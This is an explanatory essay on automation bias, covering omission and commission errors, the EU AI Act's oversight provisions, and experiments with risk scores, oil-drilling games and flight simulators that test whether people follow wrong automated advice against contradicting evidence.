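# Testing automation bias with contradicting evidence and a forced choice

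## Automation bias and the two errors it produces

Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow an automated system when other evidence available to them points to a different choice. For example, a navigation device with an outdated map may direct a driver the wrong way into a one-way street. Some drivers make the turn even though they can see a no-entry sign at the corner, which is correct. Psychologists began studying this pattern in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it in hospitals, courts and government offices.

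The navigation device is an automated aid, which is a system that alerts a person to something or recommends a decision but leaves the person to decide. Reliance on an aid means acting on its output, which is usually sensible because most aids are right most of the time. Over-reliance means following the aid even when the evidence available to the person favours another choice. For example, a driver who follows the device along a road with no signs is only relying on it, but would be over-relying on it by following it past a no-entry sign.

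The term comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. According to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), they described people in 1996 who treat a machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A cue here is any output of the machine, such as an alarm or a suggested route, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut.

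That definition describes a way of deciding that can still lead to the right answer. A driver who follows a map and never looks at road signs shows the bias on every trip, but it causes no error until the map is wrong. More recent definitions focus more on the outcome. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines it as accepting a recommendation and disregarding information that contradicts it.

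Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, go further and treat contradicting evidence as part of the concept. On their account, a pilot who follows a faulty instruction while the instruments visibly disagree may be showing automation bias. If nothing contradicts the instruction, the pilot has only been unlucky with the equipment. The evidence must also be available, meaning that a person with the expertise the job requires could, with effort, recognise it as a contradiction. If the workload makes checking unreasonably demanding, they don't count the error as automation bias.

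### Omission and commission

A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid did not report it. They make a commission error when they act on the aid's false report or wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment Lyell and colleagues published in 2017, measured both errors. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines for nine clinical scenarios, using a simulated system that could warn of possible mistakes. Failing to detect a prescribing error counted as an omission error, and accepting a false alert counted as a commission error. In the low-complexity scenarios, correct support cut omission errors by 38.3% compared with no support, and incorrect support raised them by 33.3%. The commission error rate in those scenarios was 65.8%.

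Omission and commission errors have to be measured differently. People also overlook problems without an aid, so a researcher who wants to attribute an omission to the aid has to know how often people miss the same problem unaided. This comparison doesn't work for commission errors. Skitka points out in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, that they are logically possible only with an aid, because without one there is no false directive to follow.

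Commission errors also involve a forced choice, which omission errors usually don't. The false advice recommends one action and the other evidence supports a different one, so whatever the person does follows one or the other. The driver at the corner, for example, must either turn or drive on. When an aid fails to raise an alert, it gives no recommendation that conflicts with the evidence, and a person who does nothing may never have looked at that evidence.

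Jovchevski and colleagues would soften this contrast, since they count an aid's silence as a cue too. Their example is a pilot on autopilot who doesn't correct a drift in altitude because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter no longer matches the flight plan. The pilot could have looked at the altimeter and decided that a real problem would have set off the alarm, but an observer who sees only that the pilot did nothing can't tell that decision from inattention. This is why the experiments that set an aid against other evidence concentrate on commission errors.

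A commission error alone doesn't show whether the person took in the contradicting evidence before going against it. The driver who never glanced at the sign makes the same wrong turn as the driver who read it and trusted the device. Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the aid without consulting the evidence, and in the strong form, they attend to the evidence but follow the aid anyway.

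### Complacency and algorithm aversion

Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated process, and researchers usually detect it by counting the malfunctions people miss. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which participants did two flight-simulation tasks by hand while monitoring a third that was automated. For some participants, the automation was correct at a constant rate, either 87.5% or 56.25% of the time, while for others it alternated between those rates every ten minutes. Participants relied too much on the constant systems, even the less reliable one, but relied appropriately on the alternating system. They did not over-rely on the automation when monitoring it was their only task.

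Complacency overlaps largely with automation bias. A complacent operator makes omission errors, and Jovchevski and colleagues concede that their weak form of automation bias resembles complacency. But complacency does not cover the person who checks, finds a contradiction and sides with the machine. Automation bias also does not seem to require multitasking. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in single tasks too, such as reading scans for cancer.

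People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion. They reject advice from an algorithm that outperforms human judgment, typically after seeing it err. Older work on automation calls the general failure to use a helpful aid "disuse" and over-reliance "misuse".

Dzindolet and colleagues found both misuse and disuse in experiments with similar materials. Students saw about 200 slides of terrain, each for roughly three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment, students saw the answer from a "contrast detector" before giving their own. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, which the researchers interpreted as more misuse than disuse. In other experiments, students saw the detector's answer only after giving their own, and at the end they chose whether a small reward would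 depend on their decisions or the detector's. Among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own decisions.

The experiments suggest that the same kind of person can rely too heavily on an aid in one arrangement and refuse its help in another. They don't establish that timing alone turns misuse into disuse. The first experiment measured answers to individual slides, while the later ones measured a single bet, and Dzindolet and colleagues call the comparison indirect evidence. Some students also said they bet on themselves out of fairness, because they felt they ought to earn the reward by their own work. That reason has little to do with how good they thought the detector was.

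### Three proposed causes

Mosier and Skitka proposed three reasons why people rely on automation when they shouldn't. One is that accepting an aid's answer takes less effort than gathering and weighing information. In a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, which Dzindolet and colleagues cite, many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received none. Dzindolet and colleagues note that this explanation isn't specific to machines, and they would expect people to use a human adviser's decision as a shortcut in the same way.

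Another proposed cause, specific to machine advisers, is that people credit computers with superior ability. Before seeing the slides, students in one of the soldier experiments predicted how many errors their aid would make in 200 trials. Those expecting help from the contrast detector predicted about 14 errors on average, and those expecting help from another student predicted about 46, although the instructions had warned both groups that the aid was imperfect. High expectations don't necessarily produce errors, though. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's research group found that belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance when all the information was easy to see, but mattered much less when people had to look for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that the fluent, assured prose of generative models may also lead people to trust the output more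 than they should, but the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

The remaining explanation is shared responsibility. People often put in less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and a person working with a machine may treat it as a teammate. Skitka asked 39 students who had used an aid in simulated flights how far it had let them off-load responsibility, and their agreement correlated with commission errors at 0.66 and with omission errors at 0.44. She asked after the flights, so students who had followed the aid for other reasons may have explained their behavior this way in hindsight. More recently, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* pointed to growing evidence that AI reduces users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of their decisions.

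If loafing causes misuse, high stakes should reduce it, because people work harder when failure has serious consequences. Dzindolet and colleagues predict this and suggest that misuse might vanish in combat, where some soldiers in the Gulf War reported switching their automated systems off. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a case from the 2003 Iraq War that counts against the prediction. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system accepted its classification of friendly aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong, and three aircrew died. Neither case is a controlled test, but the second makes it doubtful that danger alone prevents misuse.

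### Human oversight and the EU AI Act

This matters for regulation because human oversight of AI depends on the overseer noticing wrong output and rejecting it. If people tend to go along with the system even when the evidence against it is in front of them, an overseer adds less protection than intended.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias mentioned in the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category subject to extra safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets human overseers keep in mind that people may end up "automatically relying or over-relying" on their output, a tendency it labels "automation bias". The same paragraph requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. Both duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". These provisions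 are from the adopted text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives as consolidated at 27 July 2026.

Awareness may help. In one of Skitka's flight simulations, students taught about both kinds of error made fewer commission errors, but no fewer omission errors. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires more than awareness. At least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either error in Skitka's simulation, but those pairs worked side by side and did not check each other's conclusions independently.

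*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The authors also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. That seems reasonable, because a provider can document a warning or a training module fairly easily, but Article 14 sets no test of whether the overseer would reject a wrong recommendation.

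## Why an aid shown alone cannot reveal over-reliance

If a group of people given an aid chooses differently from a group making the same decisions without it, the aid has influenced their choices. The difference doesn't show that anyone relied on the aid too much, because people who use an aid sensibly also change their decisions.

Suppose two drivers come to an unmarked fork in an unfamiliar region, and both go left because their navigation devices recommend it. One would follow the device anywhere, while the other looked for a sign, found none, and reasoned that the device is usually right. An observer at the fork can't tell them apart, and watching more drivers doesn't help. If half of the drivers without a device go left and all of the drivers with one do, the gap of 50 percentage points measures the device's influence, but it would be the same size whether every driver was careful or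 every driver was credulous. The two kinds of driver behave differently only when something, such as a road sign, contradicts the device.

### How much a contradiction should count

Suppose exactly one of the two roads is right, each is equally likely before any advice, and the device is right 95% of the time. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) claimed the same accuracy for the teacher ratings in its experiments. A driver who always follows the device is right 95% of the time. A driver who tries to be discerning by going against it at a random 5% of forks is right only 90.5% of the time, because most of those departures reject correct advice. Adherence, the share of decisions that follow the advice, should therefore be 100%.

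Now add a second source, such as a passer-by who points down the other road. Call the device's accuracy *a* and the passer-by's accuracy *q*, and assume that their errors are independent. When they disagree, either the device is right and the passer-by is wrong, which has probability a(1 − q), or the reverse is true, which has probability (1 − a)q. The probability that the device is right, given that they disagree, is

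a(1 − q) / (a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q)

If the passer-by is right 80% of the time, then over 1,000 forks the device alone is right at 190 and the passer-by alone is right at 40. They disagree at 230 forks, and the device is right at 83% of those. A more accurate passer-by changes the result:

| Accuracy of the contradicting source | Probability that a 95% accurate aid is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
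| 0.80 | 0.83 | The aid |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | The contradicting source |
| 1.00 | 0 | The contradicting source |

If the passer-by is 80% accurate, the driver should keep following the device. This will lead to 40 wrong turns, each of which counts as a commission error. None is over-reliance, though, because the evidence as a whole favoured the device. A driver who always sided with the passer-by would avoid those 40 errors but make 190 others.

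The break-even point is where the two sources are equally accurate, even if their errors aren't independent. With two options, exactly one of two disagreeing sources is right, so the source that is right more often overall is also right in more of the disagreements. But the starting odds matter. Suppose a warning system is 95% accurate both when there is a fault and when there isn't, and the machine it monitors has a fault on one day in 25. Only 44% of the system's warnings are right. Someone who knows how rare faults are therefore has good reason to doubt a warning even when no other instrument contradicts it.

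A conflict trial is a decision in which the aid and the other evidence support different choices. It exposes a mistake in judgment only if the contradicting source is the better one and the person has reason to know that. Skitka's flight simulations met this condition because participants were told that the gauges were always accurate. If nobody can tell which source is better, choosing the aid is no more a sign of bad judgment than rejecting it.

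### Experiments on predicting reoffending

Some US courts give judges a computer-generated estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Many of the early experiments on how people use such estimates compared predictions made with and without them.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, analysed predictions from 554 people recruited online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss court before trial. The profiles gave the defendant's age, race, gender, type of offence and criminal history, and one group of participants also saw a risk score. Courts had released all the defendants before trial, so Green and Chen knew what each had gone on to do. They scored each prediction as one minus the squared difference between the prediction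 and the outcome, so a perfect forecast gets 1 and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.75.

Participants averaged 0.756 without the risk score and 0.786 with it, while the score alone achieved 0.807. The rate of false positives, where participants rated a defendant as likely to break the terms but the defendant did not, fell from 17.7% without the score to 14.8% with it. The score's own rate was 10.1%.

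Green and Chen also measured the risk score's influence on people's predictions. For each defendant, they calculated (t − c) / (r − c), where *t* is the average prediction of the group that saw the score, *c* is the average of the group that didn't, and *r* is the score. If the unaided group averages 30%, the score is 50% and the aided group averages 42%, the influence is 0.6. The influence averaged 0.61 across defendants, which suggests that participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment.

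Participants would have done better with an influence above 0.61, even though that figure might look like a sign of over-reliance. Among 156 people who described their strategy, the ten who said they followed the score completely earned the highest average, 0.81, and the nine who said they ignored it earned the lowest, 0.77. These groups are tiny and people may misdescribe what they did, but the result fits the overall averages. A researcher who used influence to identify credulous participants would probably have picked out some of the best performers.

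The comparison did reveal another kind of bias. When the risk score was higher than the unaided group's average, it influenced people more for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). This doesn't establish that they followed it too much for Black defendants, because they might equally have followed it too little for white ones.

Later in 2019, Green and Chen repeated the exercise in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, with 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging whether borrowers would default on loans. Each person made 40 predictions under one of six conditions. One group had no risk score, another simply saw it, and the rest saw it with some addition, such as an explanation or feedback on the true outcome. In both tasks, people again predicted better with the score than without it, but worse than the score used by itself. For defendants,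 average performance was 0.750 without the score, 0.774 with it and 0.803 for the score by itself. For loans, the figures were 0.757, 0.802 and 0.823.

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked for a yes-or-no answer instead. In their first study, 103 people each read 50 descriptions of defendants and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction, were told that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and answered again. They changed 390 of their 5,150 answers, 340 towards the program's prediction and 50 away from it. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report a small but statistically significant effect, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise this work as finding no significant change in people's decisions.

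Two follow-up studies tested ways to increase the advice's influence on participants. Telling them after every case whether the defendant had reoffended made no discernible difference, although with only 20 people in each condition, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Paying them for correct predictions didn't make them more responsive to the program either, but paying them to follow its advice did.

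### The objections to these experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see little sign of automatic deference in these results, but they argue that the experiments were poorly suited to detecting it because participants had no contradicting evidence from another source. In their view, an effective test adds such evidence and so "forces" people to choose between it and the automated advice.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also object to the benchmark researchers use to judge whether people follow an aid too much. Comparing people who have a risk score with people who have no advice does not show whether the effect comes from the algorithm, because any professional's numerical estimate might have influenced them just as much. They therefore propose comparing the algorithm's advice with an equivalent number from a human expert.

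Participants all read details of the case, and those details often led them to a different answer from the program's. In the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants' initial answers differed from the program's 1,458 times. It therefore goes too far to claim that participants lacked contradicting evidence.

The objection still holds in a narrower form, because participants lacked evidence strong enough to overrule the advice. In both of Green and Chen's experiments on defendants, the profiles contained the same five facts that the risk score used, plus race and gender. Someone who disagreed with the score had mostly weighed the same facts differently, and people's weighing was on average worse than the score's. Their own reading of the case was real contradicting evidence, but it was usually weaker than the score. Following the score over their own reading was therefore reasonable,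 and a high rate of following it would not have been evidence of bias.

Researchers who know the right answers can count how often people followed wrong advice. The electronic prescribing experiment and the soldier slides that Dzindolet and colleagues used both allowed this. But the count does not make up for the missing contradiction, because even the best way of using an aid produces errors when the aid is wrong.

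If people who are right 70% of the time by themselves get an aid that is right 95% of the time, and they can't tell when it is wrong, they do best by always following it. Their accuracy then rises from 70% to 95%, but it falls to zero on the cases the aid gets wrong. If those cases are no harder than the rest, they would have got 70% of them right unaided. A researcher who looked only at those cases would see a large drop in accuracy, even though always following the aid is the best policy available.

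This problem is worse when the task is to predict reoffending. A defendant whose file gives no hint of trouble may still miss a court date, making a low risk score a poor forecast. A participant who accepted the score had no evidence of this, so Jovchevski and colleagues would call the outcome bad luck.

Green and Chen made more informative use of the outcomes by checking whether people gave the risk score more weight when its prediction was better. In one of the ten combinations of task and presentation that showed people the score, they relied on it more when it was better. In three they relied on it less, and in six there was no significant relationship. This is discouraging for anyone who expects human overseers to catch a model's mistakes. But it is ambiguous as evidence of over-reliance, because attentive people could produce the same result if the profiles they read don't reveal which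 scores will prove wrong.

Participants also seemed unable to judge how accurate the risk score was overall, which anyone weighing it against other evidence needs to know. Feedback didn't solve this. After the first case or so, many of the people who saw outcomes moved their predictions towards 0% and 100%, apparently because the outcomes were all-or-nothing. In the task with defendants they scored 0.751, about the same as people with no aid.

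The proposed comparison with a human expert can show whether people treat a machine's advice differently from a person's, which the experiments on reoffending could not, but it can't show whether they treat either correctly. If 90% of participants accepted a plainly mistaken recommendation from each source, the comparison would find no difference, even though participants were over-relying on both.

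### Recording a first judgment

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people for an answer both before and after the advice, which separates agreement with the advice from influence by it. In their first study, the final answers matched the program's prediction in 3,982 of 5,150 cases, an adherence rate of 77.3%. In 3,642 of those cases, the participant had given the same answer before seeing the prediction, so only 340 matches came from a change of mind. The final answers alone might have suggested heavy reliance.

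The first answer also makes every disagreement a conflict trial, with the person's own judgment as the contradicting evidence. Participants kept their original answer in 1,118 of the 1,458 disagreements (77%). Since the program was more accurate than they were, under-reliance is the more likely failing here.

Recording a person's first answer, before they see the advice, doesn't show whether a later change of mind was justified. One person may switch because the advice prompted a second look at the defendant's record, and another because they think computers are clever, but the data would look the same. To tell whether people switch too often, a researcher also needs to know how accurate the people and the aid each are on the cases where they disagree. Even then, the researcher can judge only whether switching is a good policy in general and can't tell why someone switched in a particular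 case.

The procedure may also suppress the behaviour researchers are looking for. A person who has to answer before seeing the advice must at least look at the case, so the weak form of automation bias, in which people never consult the evidence, is unlikely to occur. In the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants could also see their first answer while giving their second, which may have encouraged them to stick with the first.

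Green and Chen included a condition of this kind, called Update, partly because it makes people concentrate on the profile before they consider the risk score. It produced the best predictions of any condition. People in it averaged 0.782 for defendants and 0.813 for loans, compared with 0.774 and 0.802 for those who saw the score straight away. That is a reason to use the procedure in practice, but it also means the results may not carry over to workplaces where the advice appears alongside the case.

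The first answers were also not really unaided. In the Update condition they averaged 0.772 for defendants and 0.799 for loans, well above the 0.750 and 0.757 of people who never saw a risk score. Both groups had the same information about the current case, but people in the Update condition had seen the score on earlier cases and seem to have learned from it, which is how Green and Chen explain the gap. Using a separate group that never sees the aid avoids this problem, but it cannot show whether individuals change their minds.

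### When the aid is worse than the people using it

*Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) used a separate unaided group and, unusually, an aid that was less accurate than people working alone. Participants played a game about drilling for oil on a map of 1,024 cells. They had 25 clicks per map and saw the oil under a cell only after clicking it. Drilling in green forest cells carried a cost that players could see in advance, while desert cells were free. The unaided control group had 27 people, and more than 400 others played with an aid that suggested where to drill next.

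Players would have scored lower in this game if they had always followed the aid. On its own, the least accurate version of the aid earned a median of 33 points per click, and the most accurate earned 74. People using those versions earned 70 and 77. Across all versions of the aid, the median was 88 points with help and 80 without on the easy map, 71 and 66 on the medium map, and 62 and 61 on the hard map. Players evidently benefited from the suggestions without simply obeying them.

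Solans and colleagues gave some players an aid that ignored the cost of drilling in forest, and told them so. This comes close to adding contradicting evidence, because a player could see that a suggested cell was green and knew that the aid had left out the cost. Scores were slightly lower with the biased aid than with the unbiased one, at 74 points against 75 when the cost was low and 71 against 74 when it was high. Only the difference at low cost was statistically significant. But a suggestion to drill in forest wasn't necessarily wrong, because enough oil would make up for the cost. The amount of oil was hidden, so a player who accepted the suggestion may have been gambling sensibly.

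Solans and colleagues measured reliance as the distance between the suggested cell and the one the player chose. Players stayed closer to the suggestions of more accurate aids, and with the least accurate aid the distance was about the same as between two random cells. The researchers conclude that players showed neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion. The scores are evidence against wholesale deference. The distances are weaker evidence, because a good aid and a good player will both choose cells near the oil. Some of the closeness would appear even if players never looked at the suggestions, and a comparison with random cells doesn't correct for this. Asking players to mark a cell before each suggestion would have helped to separate reliance from independent agreement.

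The game shows that an aid shown alone can sometimes reveal over-reliance, so "cannot reveal" is too strong as a general rule. If people do worse with an aid than without it, and the loss comes from following its suggestions, they have relied on it too much. Experimenters can detect this without planting contradicting evidence, as long as they have a way to score the decisions. But an experiment that records only whether an aid changed people's decisions cannot reveal over-reliance.

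It also largely holds for good aids, even when researchers know the right answers, because the benefits of following a good aid can hide the over-reliance. In the earlier example, people get 700 of 1,000 cases right by themselves, and the aid gets 950 right. Suppose that in 20 of the aid's 50 errors, the file contains a clear contradiction from a source that any competent reader would know to trust over the aid. Someone who reads the files gets 970 cases right, and someone who never opens them gets 950. Both do far better than people without the aid, and a researcher who saw only the totals could not know that 970 was possible. The over-reliance is confined to those 20 cases, which are hard to identify afterwards in real files, so researchers who want to observe it write the contradictions themselves.

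## Flight simulations: a false message against instruments known to be right

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, built contradictions of this kind into a basic flight simulator and had 80 undergraduates use it. Skitka's report to NASA describes the experiment in more detail, as the first of five.

Each student worked alone at a screen divided into four parts. In one part, the student used a joystick to keep a continuously drifting target circle centred on a symbol for their own aircraft. This tracking task took the most sustained attention. In another part, the aircraft moved across a map with red and blue triangles called waypoints. At each waypoint, the student had to press the button for its colour. A third part showed gauges with danger zones marked in red. If one gauge entered a red zone, the student had to press the button for that gauge,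 and if three did so together, the student had to press a reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did not respond.

The fourth part was for the aid, which only half of the students had. It reported events as they happened and gave the student instructions for responding to them.

After two five-minute practice runs, everyone completed eight flights of just over eight minutes each. The flights contained 100 events: 56 with a single gauge, 22 with three gauges and 22 with waypoints. On 88 of these, the aid gave the correct directive. On six, it gave no directive although the gauges or the map showed that a response was needed. On the other six, it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

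The researchers told the students who had the aid that it might miss events or give faulty information, and that all their other instruments were always accurate. In a questionnaire after the flights, all of these students remembered that the instruments were accurate. They therefore had no reason to believe the aid when it contradicted the instruments.

The researchers scored the two kinds of error differently. On the six events without a prompt, they counted a miss only if the student did nothing, since even pressing the wrong button showed that the student had noticed something. On the six false directives, they counted a commission error if the student's response matched the directive.

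### What the students did

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, out of 6 without a prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| False directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | No directive to follow |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students followed about 65% of the false directives. Skitka analysed the commission errors of 39 students, only one of whom made none. Nine followed all six directives and another nine followed five, so nearly half followed the aid almost every time the instruments contradicted it.

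The students with the aid also missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while the students without it missed 3% of the same events. Aviation Today gave these percentages when it covered the published article in March 2000. In the NASA report, Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but their average of 2.44 misses out of six implies an accuracy of 59%.

The aid still did more good than harm. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed, a net gain of about five. This is the pattern described in the previous section, in which a good aid's benefits hide over-reliance on it. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without the aid did better at monitoring. That is true of the events the aid failed to announce, but not of the session as a whole.

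Skitka points out that the aided students' overall accuracy, 88.67%, is almost identical to the aid's 88%. The two figures are close because the students' departures from the aid happened to cancel out. They got about five of the ordinary events wrong despite a correct prompt, and handled between five and six of the other 12 correctly despite a missing or false one.

### Whether this was over-reliance

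Commission errors can't occur without an aid, so the table has no comparison figure for the 65%. The directives probably caused the errors, because students have little reason to press the button for a gauge that is clearly normal. But the figure doesn't show that students obeyed because the directives came from a machine. They might have pressed the button just as often if a co-pilot had said that a gauge was in the red.

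The students over-relied on this adviser, since they knew the evidence against it was infallible. The experiment didn't test whether they would have trusted a human adviser less. The Dutch survey experiments later made this comparison and did not find the bias.

The workload evidently left the aided students able to notice the state of the instruments, which is what they needed to do to resist a false directive. On Jovchevski and colleagues' account, an excessive workload would excuse them, and they did have to chase a circle and respond to a gauge within ten seconds. But the students without the aid had the same circle and the same gauges, and they noticed nearly every one of the six events that the aided students often missed. The lenient scoring somewhat overstates the unaided students' performance, since they responded correctly to only 82% of the ordinary events.

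A better objection is that checking takes effort and the aid was usually right. Checking the instruments before obeying each directive is a lot of work to prevent six errors, and these were students earning course credit, with no real aircraft at risk, so perhaps relying on the aid was sensible. But it is hard to see what they gained. Their tracking was no better than that of the students without the aid, and they found the experiment just as difficult and reported the same effort. They also lost a good deal of accuracy. A student who matched the aided group on the ordinary events and the unaided group on the other 12 would have got about 95 events right instead of 89. Nobody showed that one person could do both, but 89 was probably not the best achievable result.

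The students also didn't overestimate the aid's reliability. On average, they estimated afterwards that about 82% of its directives had been correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they had followed most of the wrong ones. This doesn't fit well with the theory that people over-rely on computers because they overrate them. However, failures may be more memorable than successes, so the students could have trusted the aid more during the flights than they did afterwards.

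Students who thought the aid had given more wrong directives made fewer commission errors, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka interprets this to mean that the people who found the aid most reliable erred least, but the students estimated how often it failed, so the correlation implies the opposite. It doesn't establish that distrust protected anyone, because a student who watched the gauges would have caught more of the false directives, and so would have made fewer errors and given a higher estimate of the aid's failures.

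### Professional pilots and a false engine fire

Professional pilots may behave differently from students with ten minutes' practice, so in 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied 25 professional pilots who were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens have largely replaced dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

The best-known of these events is a false report of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, the pilots were flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400 when the aircraft's alerting system indicated that an engine was on fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire, and these did not support the message.

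Every pilot shut the engine down, although Aviation Today's account says "virtually all". On a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots said that a message from the alerting system was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Those answers provide the pilots' own standard for judging the shutdown. Without them, one could defend it as a reasonable precaution, since an aircraft can usually fly on its remaining engines and a real fire might destroy it. The pilots knew that argument at least as well as any psychologist, and they rejected it in their answers. By their own standard, they had acted on too little evidence.

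It is harder to say how common such errors are, because the false fire message was a single event and an engine fire is among the most alarming things an alerting system can report. A pilot who would shut down an engine in response might well ignore a false message about a radio frequency. Because the error rate was 100%, the fire event alone also can't show which pilots are more vulnerable or what would have helped them. As with the students, no pilots received the same false report from a human colleague for comparison.

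### Remembering indications that were not there

When the researchers asked the pilots to explain their decision, 67% remembered at least one supporting indication of fire that had not been present. They described evidence they would expect in a real fire. Mosier and colleagues put "remember" in quotation marks, and later writers often call the effect phantom memory.

This could have happened in at least two ways. A pilot who had just read that an engine was on fire might have glanced at the other instruments and misread them as agreeing. In that case, the aid had already misled the pilot, who saw no conflict and so never chose between two sources. Or the pilot might have shut the engine down without checking anything and later reported what they assumed the instruments had shown. People fill in accounts this way in ordinary conversation, and asking them to describe their reasoning encourages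 it.

An interview after the flight can't establish which of these two explanations is right. Either way, asking people what they looked at is a problematic way to study automation bias, because a pilot who sincerely reports having checked the other indicators may be wrong. That also makes it difficult to tell whether a pilot showed the weak or the strong form of the bias. The written scenarios in Skitka's NASA report remove this uncertainty by stating what both sources indicate.

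False memory can also mislead accident investigators. An investigator who interviewed these pilots without the simulator's records would have heard from many of them that the instruments had confirmed the fire. The investigator would reasonably have concluded that several instruments had failed together, when the only fault in the cockpit was one false message.

### Electronic and paper checklists

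An older simulation comes closer to providing a baseline for commission errors because it put crews in the same emergency with different aids. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied what crews did when they had to shut down an engine. Skitka, who later based a written scenario on the incident, describes it as a decision about which of two engines was more badly damaged.

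Pilots use checklists to make sure they complete every step of a procedure. A paper checklist contains no information about the state of the aircraft, so the crew has to look at the instruments. An electronic checklist can detect some of this information and mark items as complete, which saves the crew work but also gives them less reason to check the instruments.

In the simulation, 75% of the crews with the automatic checklist followed it to the wrong engine, while 25% of those with the paper version made the same mistake. Aviation Today gives the same two percentages without naming the study. This result is more useful than the 65% from the student experiment in one respect, because it also shows how often crews made the mistake without automation directing them to it. If the same held for other commission errors, part of any raw error rate would have nothing to do with automation.

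The sample was probably very small. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe a NASA experiment in which 12 airline crews flew a routine trip of four short flights. The experiment compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones, one that required the crew to acknowledge each item by hand and one that marked completed items automatically. Both researchers also co-wrote the 1992 paper, which compares the same kinds of checklist, so the engine shutdown very likely took place in the same simulation. If the 12 crews were divided equally among the three checklists, four crews used each one, and 75% against 25% means three crews out of four against one out of four. Two crews deciding differently could have closed the gap.

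The 1992 paper also makes a comparison unrelated to computers, between crews who carried out the steps from memory and crews who worked from the checklist. Mosier and colleagues conclude that relying on memory and relying on the electronic checklist's account of the aircraft are both shortcuts that discourage crews from gathering information. This is an argument for thinking of the commission error as a failure to look, of which the machine is only one possible cause. A crew that knows a procedure by heart may have as little reason to consult the gauges as a crew that relies on the electronic checklist.

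### Wrong advice about ice

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared wrong advice with no advice. They had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated landing approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wing or the tail can cause a stall, but the two call for roughly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make the situation worse.

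Nine of the pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. Both displays were sometimes wrong. Pilots with an aid handled the ice better than pilots without one when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong. The disadvantage was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

In Sarter and Schroeder's simulator, ice formed whether or not the pilots had an aid, so all of them had to choose a response to a real problem. The group without an aid therefore shows how often pilots would have gone wrong by themselves. In Skitka's simulator, by contrast, the false directive was the only reason to act.

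But Sarter and Schroeder's pilots had no infallible gauge to check the aid against. They had only the aircraft's behavior, which they had to interpret quickly while trying to land. For the reasons given in the previous section, we would expect even people who use a good aid sensibly to do worse than unaided pilots when the advice is wrong. So the experiment is weaker evidence than Skitka's that the pilots were wrong to take the advice, though it measures the harm from wrong advice more cleanly.

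McGuirl and Sarter (2006) used the icing task again with 30 pilots in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, and only partly reproduced the earlier pattern. The original groups had nine pilots each, so this isn't very surprising, and it is a reason not to rely much on the difference between telling pilots what is wrong and telling them what to do.

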